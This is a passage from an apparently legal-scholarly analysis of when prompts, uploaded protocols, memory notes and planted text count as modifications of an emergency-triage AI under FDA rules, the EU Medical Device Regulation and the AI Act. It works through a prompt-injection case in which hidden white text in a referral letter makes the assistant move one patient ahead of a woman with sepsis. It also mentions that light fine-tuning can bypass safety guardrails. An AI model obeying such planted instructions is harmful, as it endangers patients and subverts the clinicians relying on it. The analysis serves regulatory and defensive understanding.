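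Uploading a clinical protocol is not on the list. The hospital's best argument is that the vendor built the document store for this purpose, so staff who upload a file are operating the device. The first item on the list supports this, because it covers activities that the maker has explicitly authorised and that maintain the device's specifications and intended use. The argument fails if the hospital loads paediatric protocols and starts to rank children, since that changes the intended use. It is also weaker if the vendor lets the hospital write part of the system prompt, because the vendor cannot know that whatever the hospital writes will maintain the specifications, even though it has authorised the hospital to write it.

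One of the FDA's examples separates adding a capability from using it. Customer service staff can already see a device's status remotely, and somebody adds a feature that lets them control the device, including changing its settings and resetting it. Adding the feature is remanufacturing because it creates new risks, such as an accidental reset. The example does not classify each later adjustment. By the same reasoning, a company that connected a document store to a triage device that lacked one would probably be a remanufacturer, but treating each later upload as remanufacturing would need a separate argument. The Cyber Resilience Act's example of a new input element supports a similar distinction.

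The definition of a remanufacturer makes more sense if it covers only acts that leave the device changed afterward. Read literally, it would also cover the person who hid white text in the referral letter, because that act made a finished device perform outside its specifications. That person would have had to register with the FDA and obtain clearance for the letter. The letter's effect ends with the session unless the assistant saves a note about it. An uploaded protocol or a note in persistent memory remains after the session.

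### The European device rules

The European counterpart is Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Someone other than the manufacturer takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they change the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modify it "in such a way that compliance with the applicable requirements may be affected".

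This threshold is lower than the American one, because a possible effect on compliance is enough, even if it isn't significant. Article 16 also has no exemption for changes that the original manufacturer foresaw, unlike the AI Act's definition of substantial modification. Under Article 16 itself, a hospital therefore could not defend uploading a new protocol by arguing that the vendor had expected it. The hospital would have to argue that uploading a protocol does not modify the device, or that the vendor had designed and tested the assistant so well that no protocol could affect its compliance.

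Article 16 has a few exceptions, including translating the instructions and some changes to packaging. Another covers a person who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. If a nurse's question about a man with chest pain modifies the assistant at all, this exception might cover it. It would not cover the hospital's upload of a sepsis protocol, because the protocol applies to every patient in the department. A court might still hesitate to treat the upload as a modification, because that would make the hospital a manufacturer for revising a guideline, which hospitals do all the time.

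Article 16 does not list software changes. The most detailed European list is in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG)'s *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, 2023). The Commission chairs the group, which consists of member state representatives. The guidance covers "legacy devices", meaning devices certified or declared compliant under older directives before the MDR took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers may keep selling these until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, as long as they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose.

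A triage assistant that first goes on sale now is not a legacy device. The guidance is also non-binding, and it does not explain how notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess higher-risk products before sale, should review changes to an approved design. Its value here is as evidence of which software changes European device authorities consider serious. In its flowchart, a software change is significant if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

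- Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
- Does an automatic control loop replace input that the user previously had to give?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, way of presenting data or channel for exchanging data with other products?
- Does the change make the balance of benefit and risk worse?

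Under the flowchart, any change to an algorithm is significant. Under the accompanying text, a change is significant only if it affects how the device operates or what controls it, and could also alter the diagnosis or therapy. The examples of non-significant changes include an algorithm change that affects the device's control but not diagnosis or treatment.

The system prompt helps determine every ranking, so the vendor's new sentence arguably changes the algorithm, though the vendor could disagree. In an older triage program, an engineer would have achieved the same result by editing a rule in the code, and few people would deny that this changes the algorithm. The Medical Device Coordination Group also lists a change to an insulin pump's dose advisor as significant, and that function, like the triage assistant, makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Whether the urgency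 of a case counts as diagnosis or therapy is more debatable, though a patient with sepsis who waits longer for antibiotics has received different care.

The flowchart does not suit the new protocol well. The second question covers a database's structure, which does not change when one document replaces another. The upload also adds no component, interface or channel. Only the last question might apply, but the clinicians would answer no because they adopted the lower threshold expecting it to save lives. The European guidance is more lenient than the American here, because its last question covers only changes for the worse, while the FDA counts a significant improvement as a reason to submit.

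### A discrete change by an identifiable person

Both systems assume that a particular person makes a particular change and can stop to assess it first. The American regulation applies to a company whose device is "about to be" changed, the MDCG's flowchart starts from a proposed change, and Article 16 applies to a person who modifies the device. This assumption used to match practice fairly well. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. They regard this as a failure, because old models become less reliable as patients and scanners change, and they partly blame slow and expensive re-approval. But it also meant that the version used in the clinic was usually the one somebody had assessed.

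Configuration mostly fits the assumption, because an engineer edits the system prompt on a known date, and the vendor can keep both versions and test the new one before any hospital receives it. The FDA lists returning to a previous configuration as harmless, which suggests that moving to a new one may not be. Under both regimes, a vendor that has changed how its product ranks patients has a poor defence if it argues only that it added no new code.

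A change to reference data only partly fits the law's idea of a modification. Replacing the sepsis protocol at noon was a discrete act by a known member of staff. But it is unclear whether this changed the device, because the American guidance focuses on software and the European flowchart on the structure of the database. The answer may depend on the device's specification, which the vendor writes.

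Changes that come from conversation and memory fit device law's idea of a change worst. When feverish patients drop down the list at four in the morning, nobody has decided that they should. The notes about elderly patients with minor falls do come from nurses correcting the assistant, but each nurse is correcting only one ranking. The FDA's practice of comparing a device with its last cleared version would suit this case, because three months of notes could add up to a significant difference. But the maker does that comparison when it makes a change, and the build-up of notes never prompts one. Somebody would have to choose a date and compare the assistant's behaviour on that date with the cleared version's.

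The FDA acknowledged a related problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The paper, which was written for discussion by the agency's advisory committee and sets no policy, describes devices that accept free text and may receive combinations of inputs that nobody encountered during development. It can be unclear what such a device will and won't do, which makes the limits of its intended use hard to confirm. The second part of the American rule depends on those limits, because if the FDA cannot tell where a triage assistant's intended use ends, it will also struggle to tell when a change in that use is major.

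### Device law alongside the AI Act

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers published in June 2025, is the main guidance on how EU device law and the AI Act fit together. The AI Board, which brings together member states' representatives for the AI Act, also endorsed it. According to OpenRegulatory's explainer, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk systems under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, but the Act does not move them into a higher class under device law. It also explains that manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring, provided they fully meet both sets of requirements.

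*MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the joint guidance also covers changes that a manufacturer has determined in advance. But a combined procedure still involves two legal tests. If the original assessment under the AI Act covered the vendor's new instruction, the edit is not a substantial modification under that Act, but the vendor would still have to check whether device law requires its notified body to review the edit.

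### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of EU device law that could largely remove this overlap. Its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would also move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the EU product laws that the Act connects to. Osborne Clarke explains that the AI Act would then apply to AI-enabled devices only to a limited extent. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes the change as taking these devices out of the Act's high-risk requirements.

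The proposal would also move some medical software into lower risk classes. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main benefit for these devices is no longer needing a notified body's assessment. No outside assessor would therefore have approved an original version to compare a changed one against. The manufacturer would judge its own changes, subject to any checks by the authorities after sale.

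If the AI Act's requirements no longer applied, device law would have to decide largely by itself when an in-context change matters. It handles the vendor's edited prompt reasonably well but provides much less guidance on stored memory, to which the AI Act's Recital 128 could at least apply. The triage assistant might still fall under the Act, however, because the Act lists emergency triage separately, and that listing does not depend on Annex I. The final text would determine whether this listing kept the vendor under the full requirements.

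The proposal was still in the legislative process in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In August 2026 OpenRegulatory still treated most AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk under the AI Act, which suggests that the move to Section B had not taken effect. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed since then. The 2026 amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties came from a separate Commission proposal made in November 2025. If the device proposal becomes law before those duties start, makers of AI devices may never have to meet most of them.

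## The view that inputs are use of the system, not a change to it

One answer to the six triage cases is that nobody has modified anything. On this view, the conformity assessment examined a system made up of the vendor's code, the model's weights and the settings that connect them. The vendor built that system to read text and respond to it. A nurse who asks who can safely wait is using the assistant, and if the man with chest pain drops to fourth place, that is because she asked a different question.

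The argument can be written as f(X; θ) → Y, where X is whatever text the assistant reads and Y is its output. The assessor examined the function f with its weights θ. A useful function's output depends on its input, so a new ranking for a new X doesn't show that the function has changed. One way to test for a change is to give the assistant exactly the same context as before. If it returns the same ranking, allowing for random variation between identical runs, it is still the assistant that passed the assessment.

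The opposite position, taken to its limit, would make it impossible to finish assessing any system. Every context is unique because it contains a particular patient's details. If each input that affected the output also modified the system, every ranking would come from a system that nobody had assessed. Reassessing it would not help, because assessors test a system by giving it inputs, and each test case would modify it again.

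That result rules out treating every input as a modification, but someone could still argue that a few inputs are modifications. If new text is merely use, the original assessment has to show how the assistant responds to the range of text it will receive. Similarly, loading a lorry changes how it handles without modifying it, but an inspector who had tested it only when empty would know little about how well it brakes when full.

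### Which parts of the product make up the system

The argument depends on separating the artefact from its inputs. To do this, Sun and colleagues first define the model, using three tests from the work of the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system the AI Act largely follows. An element belongs to the model if it is a core component that the system needs to produce outputs, training changes its parameters, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment.

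The weights meet all three tests, but the user's prompt does not. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it reads, also fail because they depend on the input and disappear after the calculation. An adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to a frozen model, counts as part of the model.

In-context changes clearly do not modify the model. But the conformity assessment covers the whole system, which in the triage assistant would also include the interface, the code that searches the protocols, any filters on inputs or outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. Sun and colleagues likewise describe AI agents as systems that generally combine a model with other components, such as memory stores and tools. The vendor therefore cannot argue that the system is unchanged just because the weights have not changed.

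The framework supports the view well in the case of the nurse's question, because Sun and colleagues take the OECD's definition to imply that inputs originate outside the system. Their proposal has no legal force, although they suggest that the Commission could adopt it in guidelines. They also don't claim to settle when a modification is big enough to matter. They value the boundary because it helps match duties to the companies that control each part, and they think regulators should redraw it if it stops doing so.

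### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The European Commission has already set one numerical threshold for modifications, and in-context changes fall far below it. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that alter a general-purpose model someone else has trained, such as the one underneath the triage assistant. They set out when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties.

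The answer uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Let C₀ be the compute used to train the original model and C₁ the compute used to modify it. The company becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, when

C₁ / C₀ > 1/3

A standard approximation of training compute for many large language models is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. A modification would need more than 2.5 × 10²² operations to pass the threshold. If a hospital software company trained that model further on 100 million tokens of medical text, it would use about 0.003% of the original compute, far below the threshold.

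An in-context change involves no training tokens, so C₁ and the ratio are both zero, whether the change comes from a nurse's question, a rewritten system prompt or three months of stored notes. Answering a question also takes computation, but the threshold applies only to computation for training. If a company cannot find out or estimate C₀, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of either 10²³ or 10²⁵ operations, depending on the kind of model, and zero is below both.

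This test applies to general-purpose models, not to high-risk systems. The definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) concerns compliance and intended purpose, and does not mention compute. A system's compliance can change without any training, so the vendor of the triage assistant could not answer a question about its new system prompt by pointing out that it had used no training compute.

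Even for models, a compute score of zero does not mean that behaviour has stayed the same. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a convenient but sometimes poor proxy for these. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning, using very little compute, can considerably shift a model's behaviour and even bypass its safety guardrails.

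The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most developers from a provider's duties so that they can build on existing models. It adds that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The threshold shows that the Commission was willing to tie modification to training when it wanted a simple rule for models. Some scholars would instead treat certain interventions without training, such as jailbreaking, as substantial modifications.

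### Planted text as an existing weakness

On this view, the white text in the referral letter exploits a weakness the assistant already had, even though an outsider has deliberately changed how the assistant ranks patients. If an assessor had given the assistant the same letter before it went on sale, it would have put the patient at the top of the list then too.

Article 25 of the AI Act provides a further reason not to call the letter a modification. Under that article, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, although it must still cooperate with the new one. If the planted text were a substantial modification, the letter's anonymous writer would take over the vendor's legal duties, and the vendor would be partly released from responsibility because of an attack it had failed to prevent.

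Treating the letter as input keeps the vendor responsible under Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes robustness, which under Article 15(4) concerns unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, from cybersecurity, which under Article 15(5) concerns deliberate attacks by outsiders. The planted text is therefore a cybersecurity problem under the Act, although engineers might call it a robustness problem.

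Article 15(5) gives special attention to AI-specific weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced by one that doesn't infer anything, such as a set of expert-written rules. A rule-based program that only extracted the pulse, temperature and symptoms from a referral letter would not be affected by an instruction to put this patient first. The triage assistant's weakness is therefore AI-specific, and the vendor needs technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that exploit it.

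The accidental changes fall under robustness. When a run of flu cases leads the assistant to rank feverish patients lower, its behavior is inconsistent because of its interaction with a person, a cause Article 15(4) specifically mentions. The notes about elderly patients with minor falls resemble a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The article's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after sale, which Nolte and colleagues interpret as learning that updates a model's parameters. They add that a system with fixed parameters may still have to deal with such loops to stay accurate.

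Article 15(1) also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. For those who regard inputs only as use of the system, this may be the best legal answer to gradual drift, because a decline in performance would breach the law even if nobody had modified the system. But the Act does not define consistency. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could serve as a measure. A provider would record accuracy at intervals and calculate how widely the results vary around their average. They leave open how much variation is acceptable, since that depends on what the system is used for.

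A successful attack does not prove that the vendor broke the law. According to Nolte and colleagues, a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors, but against attacks it need only be resilient to a degree appropriate to the risks. The difference makes some sense, because a provider has more control over its product's faults than over attackers. The Act also allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, and no complex model can resist every attack.

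An assistant could therefore obey a sufficiently ingenious letter even though the vendor has met every requirement. In that case, there would be neither a modification nor a breach. But one line of white text is a simple attack, and the vendor would have trouble calling vulnerability to it an acceptable remaining risk in a product that decides who sees a doctor first.

Technical standards would normally settle how much protection is enough. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the draft European standards on cybersecurity and robustness for AI had not yet gone out for public comment, and the standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of the year. One question for the cybersecurity standard is where a system should enforce limits on what its model can do. The vendor could tell the assistant to ignore any instructions it finds in letters, but the model would read the planted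 text in the same context as that instruction and might follow it instead. Alternatively, ordinary software outside the model could remove hidden text before the model saw it.

### The vendor's duties after the letter

Suppose the letter arrives after the Act's high-risk duties have begun. The patient with the planted text moves ahead of a woman with sepsis, who waits an hour longer than she should and ends up in intensive care. A week later the hospital finds the white text. Several duties now apply, whether or not anybody modified the assistant.

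**Corrective action.** Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately bring it into compliance or, as appropriate, withdraw, disable or recall it. The vendor would have to tell every hospital that uses the assistant, because a letter that manipulates it in one emergency department will probably do so in others. Since the weakness puts patients at risk, the vendor would also have to immediately investigate the causes with the hospital that reported the problem and inform the authorities. In the meantime, it might switch off the feature that reads referral letters.

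Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies. After the incident, the vendor should look for earlier letters with hidden instructions, find out whether they affected any rankings, and update its risk assessment. The hospital must also monitor the assistant, following the vendor's instructions, and report what it finds.

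On this view, monitoring also deals with cases where no attacker is involved. In Schnurr's hospital example, the updated risk estimator feeds both the ward system and a system that suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and he considers Article 72 particularly relevant to such chains. On this view, the makers of the two later systems have not modified anything, but they must notice that their products have become less reliable.

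*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction to include any failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states, such as unexpected behaviour or misclassification. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness and a longer stay in hospital. Under the draft, an indirect contribution by the system is enough, for example when it wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to find.

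The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, but the nurse was using the assistant as the vendor intended. The vendor would have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 if the woman had died. It could send an incomplete report first if it needed more time to investigate.

The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's list of such alterations includes software updates, configuration changes and changes to log files. An engineer who added a warning about hidden text to the system prompt before the authorities were informed could therefore break the law by destroying evidence of how the assistant had behaved.

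If the assistant is a medical device, the vendor reports the woman's injury under device law, because Article 73 then covers only breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation defines an incident broadly, as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, including errors in use that arise from its design. The vendor again has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health.

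The MDR also covers near misses, because its definition of a serious incident includes incidents that might have led to serious harm. If a nurse had spotted the septic patient in time, the MDR could still have required a report, but the AI Act would not have. The MDR would also require the vendor to report the corrective action it took for safety reasons and send a notice to the hospitals that use the device.

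In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The hospital would have to report the woman's injury to the manufacturer within ten working days.

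These duties answer the objection that attackers would go unchecked if their text were only input. But they apply after something has gone wrong, while a conformity assessment is meant to find problems before anyone is hurt. A reassessment might also involve an outside examiner, whereas under these duties the vendor largely investigates itself. That is reasonable for an unexpected letter, but less satisfactory when the vendor rewrites the system prompt, because it could have tested the new wording before any hospital received it.

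The repair may be a modification even though the attack was not. If the vendor adds a filter that only removes hidden text, documenting it would probably be enough under the FDA's first question on software changes. But if the filter also deletes the faint small print in which some clinics record allergies, it does more than strengthen security. The AI Act is less clear, because a repair that restores compliance affects compliance if the wording is read literally. The vendor would have a stronger case that the repair is not a modification if its original assessment had provided for such filters.

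### The system prompt and the document store

The view is weakest when a text written once affects every patient for months, as in Case 4, where the vendor tells the assistant to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. Testing the assistant with the same context as before would find no change, because that context would have to include the old system prompt. By that reasoning, the vendor could turn a cautious assistant into a reckless one without this counting as a modification, which few regulators would accept.

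The usual reply is that system prompts and document stores are components of the system and not inputs to it. The formula cannot show whether this is right. Let s be the system prompt, D the document store, u the nurse's question and R the code that searches the store. Leaving out the conversation and any stored notes, the assistant computes

Y = f(s, R(D, u), u; θ)

If s and D are inputs, a new system prompt is a new input to the same function. But s and D can also be treated as part of the function, so that its only input is the nurse's question and a new system prompt produces a new function. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so the choice between them needs some other basis.

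There are good reasons to treat the system prompt as part of the system. Sun and colleagues' tables exclude it because it is an input to the model, but an input to the model can still be inside the system, as a sensor's output is inside a car. The vendor wrote the system prompt, stored it in the product and supplied it to the hospital, so it doesn't come from outside the system when a nurse asks a question.

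In some products, the prompt is most of what the provider has made. Schnurr describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on somebody else's general-purpose AI system. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. If the prepared prompt counted only as an input, a conformity assessment would have very little left to examine.

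A criminal case in China involved similar facts. AlienChat, a chatbot app, ran on another company's language model and regularly produced sexually explicit text. Its two developers argued that the model already had this ability and that their app merely exposed it. According to Sun and colleagues, a Shanghai court convicted them in September 2025 after considering their design choices, which included changes to the system prompts. The developers have appealed. The case concerned obscenity, not modification, so it has no direct bearing on EU law, but it shows a court treating prompts as part of what developers build.

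The Commission's draft on incidents supports the same conclusion, since it lists configuration changes among the ways a provider might alter a system. That passage is meant to preserve evidence, and "alter" could have a different meaning elsewhere in the Act. Still, it would be odd if editing the system prompt counted as altering the system during an investigation but not at other times.

The reply therefore works for the system prompt, but it narrows the view, because anyone who relies on it has to accept that case 4 is a change to the system even though the code and weights are the same. Whether that change is substantial depends on the rest of the definition.

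The document store is a harder case. Sun and colleagues class an integrated store as a component, but they list the status of retrieved data among their unresolved questions. Nolte and colleagues include databases among the possible components of an AI system. Neither classification settles whether changing the store's contents changes the system. If the assistant also looks up patient records in a database, that database changes every time a patient arrives in the emergency department. Treating each new record as a modification would again mean that the assessment never ends.

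One way to separate inputs from changes to the system is by the text's purpose. A patient record describes one case, while the sepsis protocol tells the assistant how to rank every later case, much as the system prompt does. By this test, the new protocol in case 3 would be a change to the system, and the nurse's question and ordinary letters would be inputs. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how the text affects the assistant's behaviour, how long it lasts and how many patients it reaches. It does not follow from the idea that the assessed artefact has stayed the same.

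The same instruction can also come from either a user or the vendor. Suppose a nurse starts her shift by telling the assistant to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. She is using the product, and her instruction lasts only for that session. If the vendor puts the same sentence in the system prompt, it changes the product for every hospital. The model may respond the same way to both, but it is reasonable for the law to distinguish them, because the vendor can test its sentence in advance and the nurse can't.

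The distinction between use and change begins to fail if the hospital's management orders every nurse to paste in that sentence at the start of each shift. Within the hospital, this would have almost the same effect as a new system prompt, although nobody would have changed a component. Article 26 requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use, so the vendor could forbid the practice there. If it has not, this view offers no good reason to treat the hospital's order differently from a single nurse's question.

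Stored memory is the most awkward case. Much like the protocol, the notes about elderly patients with minor falls sit in a component, affect every later ranking of such patients and may last for years. But no engineer or manager wrote them as a rule for the assistant to follow. A defender of this view could say the vendor designed the assistant to take and use notes, so the growing file is part of its normal operation.

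That defence means the original design must be judged by whatever the notes later do. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If the triage assistant's memory causes this kind of drift, a vendor who claims that three months of notes have not modified the assistant must also accept that it should not have passed its assessment.

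## The view that changed behaviour means a changed system

On this view, a system that starts to behave differently, in ways that matter to the people it affects, is no longer the system that passed the assessment. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the risk to all three comes from what a system does. If a triage assistant moves a patient with sepsis down the list and she waits too long, the harm to her is the same whether an engineer retrained the model, the vendor rewrote the system prompt, or three months of notes shifted the rankings.

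Suppose two vendors sell identical triage assistants, and both want theirs to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. One retrains the model, which changes its weights from θ to θ′. The other adds a sentence, s, to the system prompt. Prompts can't always reproduce the effect of retraining, but suppose this one does. Then, for every context X that comes up in practice,

f(X; θ′) = f(s, X; θ)

Nurses and patients could not tell the two products apart. If the law required a new assessment of only the first, it would be regulating the engineers' methods, even though both products posed the same danger to patients.

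Measurements of behaviour don't depend on how the system was changed either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) contains a model compliance report on a system that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The report treats this fall as evidence on whether the update was a substantial modification, but leaves the decision to lawyers because Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold. If a new system prompt had caused the same fall, just as many patients would have missed the advice.

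Nurses also rely on what they have learned about the assistant. A nurse who knows that it tends to underrate chest pain may routinely move such patients up, and after the vendor's edit she will move them too far. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how such experience goes out of date when a system changes and its users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. The paper's account covers changes to data pipelines, thresholds and interfaces as well as to the model.

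### Ferrario's account of identity

Not every change in behaviour can make a new system, so the view needs a rule for which changes do. Philosophers debate a similar puzzle about the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals remains. If replacing any part of a thing made it a new thing, replacing one plank would make a new ship, and every retraining would make a new AI system.

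Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, avoids that result by adapting a theory of artefacts from the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. They identify an artefact by its function and by how it is supposed to work in its social setting, so it can survive the loss of its parts. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, then applies the theory to the AI Act. A system remains the same between two dates if and only if three things remain the same:

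- **Its techno-function**, the technical task it performs, such as ranking patients by urgency.
- **Its trustworthiness profile**, the set of commitments that define proper functioning in its setting. These may concern accuracy, robustness, fairness or explanations, and the provider documents how far the system will meet each one.
- **Its trustworthiness level**, an overall measure of how well the system is meeting those commitments at a given time.

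The list does not include code or weights, so a system can become a different one while its weights stay frozen, and retraining it does not necessarily make it a different system.

If the third condition required exactly equal scores, every system would soon fail it. Ferrario suggests dividing the possible scores into a few broad levels, so that small changes within a level don't count. A move from one level to another would be a reason to consider a new conformity assessment. He prefers an overall measure, like a car's certificate of roadworthiness, because separate alerts for each commitment would be triggered too often.

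Ferrario's example is an emergency department system that sorts patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mainly older patients, and the provider responds with a month of overnight retraining, new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. On his account, the clinicians have a good case because the fairness constraints and explanations altered the system's profile, so the original system no longer exists unless the original commitments allowed for such changes.

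Ferrario argues that the Act already follows much of this logic. The conformity assessment records the purpose and the requirements, monitoring checks that the system still meets them, and a substantial modification brings the assessed system to an end. But the Act has no overall trustworthiness level, and Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, whereas Ferrario's third condition can fail without one. For example, an outbreak could lower the system's level by bringing in patients unlike those in the tests. He presents the account as a way for auditors to make their reasoning explicit, and he hasn't tested it as a compliance procedure.

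### The protocol, the prompt and the notes

Ferrario writes mainly about updates and retraining, but his three conditions can also apply to changes in context. Suppose the triage vendor's documentation defines three levels:

- **High:** the assistant underrates fewer than 5% of serious cases and overrates fewer than 25% of minor ones.
- **Medium:** it misses the high level but underrates fewer than 10% of serious cases and overrates fewer than 40% of minor ones.
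- **Low:** anything worse.

At its assessment the assistant underrated 8% of serious cases and overrated 12% of minor ones, which put it at the medium level.

In case 3, the hospital replaces its sepsis protocol. The assistant still ranks adult emergency patients, so its function is the same. Its profile is also the same if the vendor promised rankings that follow the hospital's current protocols. Checking its level means scoring test cases under the new protocol. If the assistant applies the new protocol as well as it applied the old one, its error rates stay the same and the system is unchanged, even though many patients have moved up or down the list. If it misreads the new threshold and underrates 11% of serious cases, it falls to the low level and becomes a different system.

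The hospital uploads the same file either way. Ferrario's account allows rankings to change a great deal as long as the assistant remains equally reliable. This makes it easier to defend than the view that any change in behaviour means a changed system.

In case 4, the vendor's new sentence leaves function and profile the same. If it halves the underrating of serious cases to 4% and doubles the overrating of minor ones to 24%, the assistant rises from the medium level to the high level. The third condition requires the same level, so this improvement makes the assistant a different system. Ferrario's practical advice is milder, since he gives a lasting or combined decline as the reason for a new assessment. The outcome also depends on where the vendor set the thresholds. If the high level had allowed only 20% of minor cases to be overrated, the assistant would have stayed at medium and remained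 the same system.

In case 6, nurses' corrections lead the assistant to rank elderly patients with minor falls low. A few of those falls are not minor, because the patient has an injury such as a slow bleed inside the skull. Suppose these patients make up 5% of all serious cases, and the notes raise the share of them that the assistant underrates from 8% to 28%. The overall rate rises by

0.05 × (28 − 8) = 1 percentage point

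It is now 9%, so the assistant is still at the medium level. By the three conditions it is the same system, although it is three and a half times as likely as before to underrate an elderly patient with a hidden injury. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) warns that a model can stay accurate on a benchmark while becoming inconsistent on the edge cases that matter clinically.

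The vendor could add a separate commitment for each age group and lower the level whenever the assistant broke one. Each added commitment would protect another group, but it would also bring back the frequent alarms that Ferrario wanted to avoid.

The account does have the advantage of giving gradual change a date. If somebody was measuring the overall rate and it passed 10% in the fourteenth week, the old system ended that week.

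Ferrario applies the same three conditions to two systems that exist at the same time, because he finds no criterion in the Act for comparing them. If one hospital's notes lower its assistant to the low level, that installation and the one in the next town are different systems, and test results from one no longer count for the other. This could help a vendor decide which hospitals to warn after an accident, but it could also turn one assessed product into dozens of legally separate systems, each with its own memory.

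### Choosing a prompt to avoid the law

If the law treats retraining as a modification and prompting as mere use, companies have a reason to prefer prompting. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines this kind of incentive through "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such conduct must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose and save the company money.

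Yew and colleagues expect some deployers to limit their technical changes to avoid making a substantial modification, which would give them the provider's duties. A deployer could steer the system with text prompts instead of fine-tuning the model, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, so the deployer could save a lot of money.

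They support the prediction with older cases. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, its rule depended on the technique used to produce them. Some seed producers therefore turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them seeds with similar qualities that were not technically genetically modified.

The argument has limits. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new, and no court had yet interpreted it. Companies also have honest reasons to choose prompts, which are easy to write and withdraw. The tactic works only if the Act doesn't treat prompting as a modification, and Article 3(23) names no technique, so a regulator could apply the definition as written to prompting.

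A test based on behaviour would encourage a different kind of avoidance. Yew and colleagues describe "benchmark shopping", in which developers of general-purpose models choose tests that make their models look less capable so that they are regulated less heavily. A triage vendor could similarly define its trustworthiness levels so broadly that the assistant would hardly ever leave one. Ferrario proposes that providers declare and justify their measures, weightings and boundaries in a standard format. An auditor could then at least see that a level was suspiciously broad.

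### Hacker and Holweg's test

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, try to combine a simple rule about technique with an examination of effects. They ask when a company that alters somebody else's general-purpose model should take on a model provider's duties, and they consider three approaches:

1. Presume that every instance of fine-tuning is substantial unless thorough tests show that the risks are materially unchanged. This takes risk seriously but asks a great deal of small companies.
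2. Rely on the Commission's threshold of one third of the original training compute. This is easy to apply but misses changes that need little training or none.
3. Use the compute threshold and also look for harmful consequences, and treat the modification as substantial if either one points that way.

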